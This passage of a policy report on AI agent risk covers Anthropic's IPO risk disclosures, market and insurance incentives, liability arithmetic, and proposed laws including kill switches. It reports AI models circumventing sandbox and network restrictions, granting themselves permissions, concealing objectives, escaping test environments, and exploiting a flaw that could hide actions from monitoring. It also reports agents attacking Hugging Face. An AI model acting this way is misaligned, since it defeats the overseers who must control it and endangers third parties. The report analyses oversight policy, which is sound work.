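Such a study would be large but feasible. If agents watched by a person caused harm in one run in 1,000, each group would need about 23,500 runs to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. About 260 practices per group could produce that many by running an agent every night for three months, though the study would need somewhat more because runs at the same practice resemble one another. It could settle whether technical limits can replace human monitoring for common harms such as wrong messages and lost files,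 but it would be far too small to measure the risk of a rare disaster.

A company that plans to replace manual approval with an automatic check could help test which prevents more harm. It could switch a random half of its accounts three months before the rest and compare the harm in the two groups over that period.

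## How developers, investors and insurers weigh the risk

Developers have to decide how much to spend on safeguards and long trials. Anthropic gave an unusually full account of what it thinks could go wrong in the prospectus for its initial public offering, published on 26 October 2026. According to Mint, 93 of the 335 pages (28%) are about risks. The prospectus for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June, had 38 pages on risks out of more than 250.

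Anthropic's admissions about its own models are a better guide to danger than the number of pages its IPO filing devotes to risks. Any company selling shares in the United States has to describe its risks, and warning investors makes the company harder to sue for misleading them. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

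### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It gives three possible causes: goals that differ from what people intended, mistakes in specifying the objective, and self-preserving behaviour.

According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic tells investors that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". The company also concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and have sometimes failed.

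Anthropic itself uses agents heavily. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. A misaligned model could therefore weaken the research meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

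Deciding whether to release a model is a judgment call, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some abilities may become apparent only after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". That expense gives the company a financial reason to test carefully, but only for faults it expects someone to notice.

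Readers disagree about how candid these disclosures are. The investor Byron Deeter, whose firm owns part of Anthropic, praised the company's "unique set of disclosures" in September. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The complaint has some merit, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is much starker than saying "concerns have been raised".

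Investors learned little about what Anthropic spends on safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, found no figure in a September draft of the filing, in which Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Anthropic separately disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, so it can't show whether Anthropic spends enough, but publishing it every month would at least show a trend.

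Investors can't yet compare Anthropic's account with one from OpenAI. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but later postponed it until 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### What the share price shows

Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that the company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The closing price valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, or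 $1.75 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

The share price is not evidence that investors consider the company safe. If they believed there was a 2% chance that an accident would make the shares worthless, that would take only $1.66 off a price of $83. The shares moved by more than $14 between the opening and the close, and the research firm PitchBook had estimated their value at $79, so a discount of $1.66 would be impossible to detect.

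Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid, however much harm the company does to others. They have no financial reason to account for the risk of human extinction, since all their other investments would become worthless too. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's bonds would then be as worthless as its shares.

Before the sale, analysts worried mostly about money. Janice Quek of the research firm CFRA told WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) that people feared an AI bubble and doubted that the investment would pay off. In the Los Angeles Times, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research asked what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow. Investors who think this way care about accidents to the extent that accidents slow sales.

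Some evidence suggests that investors dislike a slowdown. Amodei called for one on 12 September, and over the next two trading days the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Traders feared that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Prices recovered after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman stressed that their companies wouldn't invest less, though enthusiasm for a new assistant from Meta also helped. Two days of trading are not enough to show how investors would treat a single company that paused.

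Outside shareholders can't easily vote to make Anthropic move faster. A company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company also warns investors that its leaders may make decisions against their financial interests. This gives the founders unusual freedom to hold a model back, but it also makes restraint depend largely on seven people who each now have more than $20 billion in shares.

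### Why developers hurry

Anthropic acknowledges that new models drive its revenue, and it describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and during October its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The timing suggests that the new model helped, but seasonal demand may explain some of the increase.

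Most of Anthropic's revenue growth comes from customers who pay by use. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion and subscription revenue by $6.5 billion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). An agent that works all night uses the model far more than a person who asks a few questions, so the company earns more when these customers leave agents running.

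Businesses evidently expect to benefit as well. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over 12 months, up from about 1,500 in 2025. Their spending shows demand but not what they gained. If a business pays $100,000 for agents that save $150,000 in wages and make $70,000 worth of mistakes, it loses $20,000, but Anthropic's revenue is the same as if the agents had made no mistakes.

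Rivals add to the pressure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading and claimed that the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work for a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new models to businesses on quality and price. A developer that had spent those weeks on further testing would have had an older, more expensive product to sell.

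A News reports that Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. It has to pay some suppliers even if it doesn't use the computers, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* explains. One set of contracts, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a two-month pause left that capacity idle, Anthropic would still pay about $6.2 billion for it.

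But Anthropic could afford such a pause. It has about $230 billion in cash after the share sale, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Even if revenue only covered its other costs, the payments due in the next year would take less than a third of that cash. It could also keep selling its existing models and use the idle computers to serve customers or do safety research. So, at least for now, the fear of losing customers to a rival explains the hurry better than the bills do.

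Anthropic also argues that it should stay ahead because making AI safe requires more powerful AI. This may be true of some research, since studying a weak model can't reveal every danger of a strong one. But the belief is also convenient for a company that sells powerful models, and it gives no indication of when the company should stop.

### How much restraint companies have shown

Both leading laboratories have slowed something down in 2026, and most of what they stopped has restarted in some form.

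| Act of restraint | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Amodei called on 12 September for slower development | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September |

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, the company set teams of agents to break out of their own test environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It also chose not to resume training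 the model that had reached the internet.

The pause was short but more than symbolic, because it produced repairs. However, OpenAI decided for itself when to end it and didn't tell the public until 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

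Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because customers were waiting for it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Those faults are serious in an unattended agent, and paying customers would dislike them too, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. Its customers got a replacement less than two months later.

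Anthropic also paused some of its training environments, though not all training. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei goes much further and calls for the whole industry to slow down. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would give researchers time to work on alignment and could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The releases that followed show that the essay changed little in the short run. They don't strictly contradict him, since he was proposing a collective slowdown and Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 by then. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless its rivals do.

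Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook suggested that the calls for caution were meant to win over investors before the companies went public, and that the largest laboratories could use their safe image to keep smaller rivals out. The timing fits his account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that executives became alarmed after a summer of serious incidents, and the companies could benefit from talking about the risk even if their concern was sincere.

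### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with published goals that it grades itself against.

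Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the danger depends on what every developer does. If five developers each independently add a 1% chance of disaster, the combined risk is about 4.9%. If one pauses, the risk falls to about 3.9%. That company bears all the losses from pausing, and the risk may fall less if its customers move to a less careful rival.

This is a real difficulty, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the risk stays at 4.9%. The argument is also a better reason for a company to want its rivals to make the same promise than to give up its own. A company that keeps such a promise lowers the part of the risk it controls and gives others an example to point to.

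Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. Then, on the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that sounds close to the old one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that Anthropic will pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He attached no condition about rivals, but he also named no test that a model would have to fail before the company stopped, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

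### What insurers exclude and cover

Many insurers would rather not cover harm caused by AI agents. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law. The filings don't show how many businesses have such an exclusion in their policies.

Some exclusions apply only to claims "for" a particular loss, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output. If the practice's agent emailed a patient the wrong address and the patient slipped on the stairs there, an ordinary liability policy might cover the injury, but an insurer with the broader exclusion could argue that the injury arose out of an email written by AI.

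Older policies that don't mention AI may cover an agent's mistakes by default, which insurers call "silent" coverage. But these policies can contain general exclusions for data loss or professional services that an insurer could apply to those mistakes.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but these have gaps of their own. Some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the practice's software supplier switched to a newer model, the owner could lose her cover without knowing. Other policies exclude systems that the customer can't explain. That condition would be ill-suited to a language model, since Anthropic itself concedes that developers can't fully control a given output.

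Having to declare the model and its purpose constrains the deployer at least mildly. An insurer could ask for much more, such as a sandbox, a spending cap or tested backups, and charge less to customers who have them. Bloomberg Law recommends that businesses use human oversight, testing and limits on access because insurance may not pay, but it doesn't present these as conditions insurers commonly set.

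The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI insurance with the early years of insurance against computer attacks. Insurers first covered such attacks under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, and eventually sold separate policies. AI insurance may well develop similarly for common losses such as an unauthorised payment. The comparison is less helpful for a failure that affects thousands of customers at once, because an insurer relies on most of its customers not claiming in the same year.

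Developers also have trouble getting insurance. In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic tells its investors that a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover.

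### When other people bear the cost

A firm can profit from releasing a harmful agent for the same reason that an owner can profit from running one, which is that other people bear most of the cost. Suppose early release earns the firm 10, in millions of dollars, and carries a 2% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is

0.02 × 1,000 = 20

The firm bears 30% of this harm, or 6, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. Strangers bear the other 14. Even a careful, well-informed firm could therefore release the agent, because it gains 10 − 6 = 4 on average, while society as a whole loses 20 − 10 = 10.

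If the law made the firm pay for all the harm, release would cost it 20 and earn it 10, so it would wait. Having to pay for any share of the harm above 50% would change its decision in this case.

Liability also affects which safeguards are worth buying. Suppose the firm could spend 5 on a better sandbox that cut the chance of harm from 2% to 0.4%, and so cut the expected harm from 20 to 4. A firm that bears 30% of the harm would earn 10 − 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 with the sandbox and 4 without it, so it would not buy it. A firm that bears all of the harm would buy the sandbox, because it would earn 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 with it and lose 10 without it.

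| The firm's situation | Its best choice | Result for the firm | Result for society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bears 30% of the harm | Release without the sandbox | +4 | −10 |
| Bears all of it and can pay | Release with the sandbox | +1 | +1 |
| Is liable for all of it but has only 200 | Release without the sandbox | +6 | −10 |

Insurance can produce the same good result as full liability. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, full cover would cost the firm 20 without the sandbox and 4 with it, so the firm would buy the sandbox. This works only if the firm is liable for all the harm or has to insure against all of it. A firm that expects to pay 30% of the harm needs cover only for that 30%, so insurance doesn't change its decision.

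The insurer also has to know that the sandbox reduces the risk. It would need to see about 750 comparable releases without harm to be 95% confident that the chance of harm per release was below 0.4%. No insurer has records like that for agents. An insurer that can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one will charge the same premium for both, so customers will have no financial reason to pay for the better one.

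The last row of the table shows the hardest problem. A firm with assets of 200 can't pay more than 200, whatever a court orders, so its expected cost is 2% of 200, or 4. It has even less reason to be careful than the firm that bears 30% of the harm. Compulsory insurance for another 300 would raise the total cost to 10, which only equals what the firm earns from release. Any harm beyond what the firm and its insurers can pay together has no effect on the firm's decision. If the harm were human extinction, the firm would pay nothing, because no courts or claimants would remain.

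How soon a firm reaches this point depends on its size. Anthropic could pay for many thousands of outages like the 30-hour one at PocketOS, so liability could influence how it handles most of the harms seen so far. Sigil Wen, who said he had maxed out his credit cards to keep his self-funding agents running, would presumably run out of money much sooner.

The example also leaves out benefits to other people. If users gained 15 more from the early release than they paid for it, society would gain 10 + 15 − 20 = 5, yet a firm that had to pay for all the harm would still wait. Making developers fully liable can therefore delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. This objection to full liability is fair when the harm is ordinary and people can be compensated for it, but it is much weaker when the people harmed gain nothing from the agent, as with Hugging Face or the volunteers who maintain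 a public software project.

### What would show that market pressure works

Anthropic told investors it believes that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Now that its shares trade every day, researchers can begin to check this. They could compare how the share price moves, relative to other technology shares, when Anthropic discloses a harmful incident and when it delays a model for safety reasons. If the price falls more after incidents than after delays, investors are giving the company a reason to be careful; if the reverse is true, they are giving it a reason to be less careful. Researchers would need many such events to tell, because a single day's price movement can have many causes.

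Customers' behavior could provide better evidence, because unreliable agents harm them directly. Suppose two products perform equally well and one has a serious incident. If many more of its customers than the other's leave over the following six months, the failure has cost its developer money. Anthropic worries that an accident at any leading laboratory could damage the whole industry's reputation. If customers do blame the whole industry, careful developers also lose business, and the market rewards caution less than it should.

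Insurers would provide a third kind of evidence if they charged lower premiums for agents with tested limits and developers added those limits to get the discount. So far, there are more signs of insurers excluding AI from coverage than of insurers basing premiums on how well it is constrained.

The most convincing case of the market restraining a developer would be one in which the developer published a safety test and its pass mark in advance, and a model that customers wanted then failed. The developer would have held the model back until outside evaluators confirmed that it passed, giving up a known amount of revenue while its rivals went ahead. To attribute the delay to the market rather than the developer's conscience, one would also want to see customers, investors or insurers treat that developer better afterwards than the ones that hadn't waited.

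## Which constraints should be mandatory

If customers, investors and insurers don't give developers enough reason to be careful, legislators can require particular constraints. Most binding law so far concerns the companies that train powerful models, and very little covers how the owner of the practice sets up her mail agent.

### What the law already requires

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and identifies four duties they all share. A developer must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of its models and reduce those risks. The US laws apply these duties to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

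| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers and deployers of AI in areas such as hiring and education | Human oversight, logs, accuracy | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, with extra duties for the riskiest models | Risk assessment, security and incident reports for the riskiest models | In force |
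| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Safety framework, incident reports, protection of whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties and a yearly independent audit | Audits begin in 2028 |

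The EU's rules on high-risk uses come closest to a rule for unattended agents. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that a person can oversee and halt them, with a stop button or something similar. An agent that ranked job applicants would fall under the rules, while one that moves physiotherapy appointments probably wouldn't. The EU has postponed the rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

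California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes SB 53 as mostly a reporting law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving about 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that a reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it may well not have been reportable.

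California law covers some of what happens inside a laboratory. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. For models below the frontier, the statute only encourages incident reports, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act place no duties on deployers. Someone who leaves an OpenClaw agent running all night does not have to publish or report anything under either law. Ordinary law still applies to that person, including the law against breaking into computers. In June, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

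### What companies can choose to follow

The frameworks written specifically for agents are voluntary. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) names two of them, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI and the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched in February. A business can use them to decide how to supervise an agent, but neither imposes a penalty for ignoring it.

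The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The June executive order also sets up a voluntary scheme in which the government can examine a powerful model for 30 days before its release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which the industry thought too long.

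A voluntary standard can become binding if a customer puts it in a contract. Mayer Brown, a law firm, recommends that companies write down each agent's purpose, the systems it may use, the actions that need approval and the actions it must never take. A large company can negotiate such terms with its supplier, but a small practice usually has to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. Martin isn't a party to the contract, so it may do little for him when the agent moves the wrong appointment.

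### Eight candidate duties

Legislators and researchers repeatedly discuss eight duties that the law could impose. A few politicians would go further, such as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who plan a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently. The table assumes that a self-hosted agent runs on its user's own machine, as OpenClaw usually does.

| Duty | Main cost | Effect on self-hosted agents | Documented harm it might have prevented or reduced |
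| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents identify themselves | Very low | The user can remove the notice | The software maintainer could have traced the agent that attacked him, if the notice named its owner |
| Narrow permissions | Set-up time and some blocked work | Users can loosen them, but outside services can enforce them on any agent | The PocketOS deletion |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Delay and reviewers' time | The user can switch it off | The deletion of Summer Yue's inbox |
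| Logs | Storage and a second copy of private data | The user can delete them | None directly, but investigators would find causes sooner |
| Stop mechanism | Lost service whenever someone uses it | The model's supplier can cut off access, unless the model runs locally too | Part of the Hugging Face attack |
| Independent testing | Fees and later releases | Covers the published version but not altered copies | Possibly the escape from OpenAI's sandbox |
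| Incident reports | Staff time | Almost none | Later incidents with the same cause |
| Liability or compulsory insurance | Premiums and some delayed products | Depends on finding the owner | None directly, but victims could recover their losses |

### Duties that shape what an agent can do

**Identification.** The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them. Two members of Congress announced it in September but hadn't yet introduced it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

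The main argument against making agents identify themselves to websites, which could then block them, is Perplexity's comparison of its assistant to a human one. Requiring agents to identify themselves to patients is much less controversial. A chain of clinics could add a notice to a random half of the appointment confirmations its agent sends, then compare how many wrong appointments patients correct in time with and without it. Since the notice takes up only one line of text, even a small improvement would justify it.

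Researchers broadly support least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Mayer Brown recommends read-only access by default, caps on transactions and lists of permitted tools. OpenClaw's developers, however, defend giving agents broad permission to run commands by default. Legislators can't specify the right permissions for every job, but they could require developers to ship agents with narrow permissions that users have to widen deliberately.

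It could also require services to offer credentials with limited permissions. Railway gave every credential full powers, so PocketOS couldn't have restricted its agent properly. This requirement would help limit self-hosted agents too, because a hosting company can refuse a deletion wherever the agent runs. A developer could test limited permissions as a default by giving them to a random half of its new users, comparing the harm and unfinished work in the two groups, and counting how many users switched the default off. If nearly everyone switched it off within a week, it would protect very few people.

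The UN panel wants explicit criteria for when an agent must defer to people. Mayer Brown suggests that companies base them on whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data is and what legal effect the action has. Anthropic, by contrast, has shifted most approval decisions from people to a classifier, after its testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

That result is a strong argument against a law requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against requiring it for a short list, such as permanent deletions, public posts and payments above a set amount. If an agent requested approval for one or two irreversible actions a night, its owner would have few enough requests to read properly in the morning. The randomised comparison of human approval with enforced limits should include a group that requires approval only for irreversible actions, which would show whether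 even the short list is worth the delay.

Mayer Brown wants logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did and check whether it had permission. The main objection is privacy. A law could limit the problem by requiring the deployer to record every action but delete the text of messages after, say, 30 days. Logs are worth requiring if investigators who have them find the cause of an incident more often than those who don't. Researchers could test this if incident databases recorded which logs were available in each case.

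### Duties to test, report and pay

**Independent testing.** Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would set up licensed organisations to assess developers. Industry has fought such requirements before. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California's dropped one from SB 53.

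The Illinois audits check compliance, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak framework. Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel of four experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

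California isn't ready to do this yet. Its agencies have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to complete the main work on a register of auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The state could use the time to test how well auditors find faults. If it hid 30 faults in test systems and an auditor found them all, it could be 95% confident that the auditor would miss no more than about 10% of similar faults. An auditor who found only half of them would provide much less protection than someone relying on the certificate would expect.

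**Incident reports.** SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Newsom's panel would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours and keep a 24-hour limit for "imminent catastrophic risks", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The panel also wants companies to report more kinds of incident.

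The wider scope probably matters more than the shorter deadline. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the public knew of at most a third of them. A deadline also has no effect until the company notices the incident, and OpenAI missed several warning signs before July.

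Opponents in Congress want to avoid different rules in every state. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, circulated an outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no new bill text had followed. If the original wording became law, it could block much of what Newsom's panel recommends.

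Mandatory reports would be justified if they led companies to fix shared faults, but they would mainly create paperwork if nobody used them. Regulators could check whether the reports lead to fixes by warning a random half of the companies likely to have a fault and seeing whether that half fixes it sooner than the rest.

**Liability and insurance.** California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made the largest developers more clearly liable for harm, and several of them opposed it. The owner of a self-hosted agent may be unable to pay for harm or impossible to find. Compulsory insurance could help when the owner can't pay, but it would work much better with a duty to identify the owner.

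Legislators would need evidence that insurers can tell safe agents from unsafe ones. They could start by requiring businesses whose agents spend other people's money to carry modest insurance, then check after two years whether those with tested limits on their agents had fewer claims. If not, compulsory insurance would still compensate victims but would give deployers little reason to add those limits.

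### The stop mechanism returns

By June 2026 the stop mechanism, or "kill switch", seemed to have lost political support. SB 1047 had required one, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The summer's incidents revived support for the idea. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, ordered a study of kill switches in September and published his panel's recommendations on 18 November.

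The panel's recommendations, none of which are law, call for large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. They would also let the state order a company to contain a dangerous system if the company refuses to do so. Newsweek reports that the panel envisions several layers of intervention instead of an on-off switch. The recommendations also include a power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

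The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate proposal in the US Congress, although the Slaughter and May article lists it among state bills. It was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' official record, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Five advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, supported it in the sponsors' announcement, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

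| | California panel's recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could order a shutdown | State officials | The secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | After finding that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| Who would carry it out | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 48 hours | 15 days |
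| Position in late November 2026 | Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

The Act would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Lieu hopes to pass the Act before the current Congress ends in early January. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position, since House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and will control the House.

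The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which a company deliberately provokes bad behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model. Congress could fix this by exempting tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

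### Who would give the order

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that legislators haven't settled who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, in *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch mainly with developers. According to the newspaper, developers have a reason to hesitate to use it because they are competing to build more powerful systems, but a government with the switch would gain a great deal of power over private companies.

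The US government has already used this kind of power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone. More than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted most of the restrictions on 30 June.

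The order relied on export-control law. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government had enormous power over these models but no coherent standard for using it. This objection partly supports passing a kill switch law. Officials can still improvise such orders without one, and a good law would set out the grounds for an order and the limits on it.

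Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, expects officials to misuse a kill switch or cause unforeseen problems. He also doubts that they could act fast enough, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The Hugging Face attack supports his point about speed. The company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour over five full days. At that rate, agents could take another 7,000 actions in the 48 hours a developer has to file a report.

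Even a developer can be too slow if it relies on people to react. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected another escaped agent within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. An automatic stop triggered by the detection would have been much more useful there than a government order. The lawyer Parag Amin compared kill switches to fire extinguishers in Newsweek. The comparison best fits a switch held by the company, because the person nearest a fire can use an extinguisher without waiting for an official.

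A government order is still useful when a company refuses to act, as the California panel proposes, but the company needs a strong reason to obey it. The federal bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion is about $222 million a day, so if an order stopped all its sales, the fine would be only about 9% of the revenue it would lose by obeying. The fine alone might not be enough, although a court could add pressure and few companies would want to defy the government in public.

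### What a kill switch would shut off

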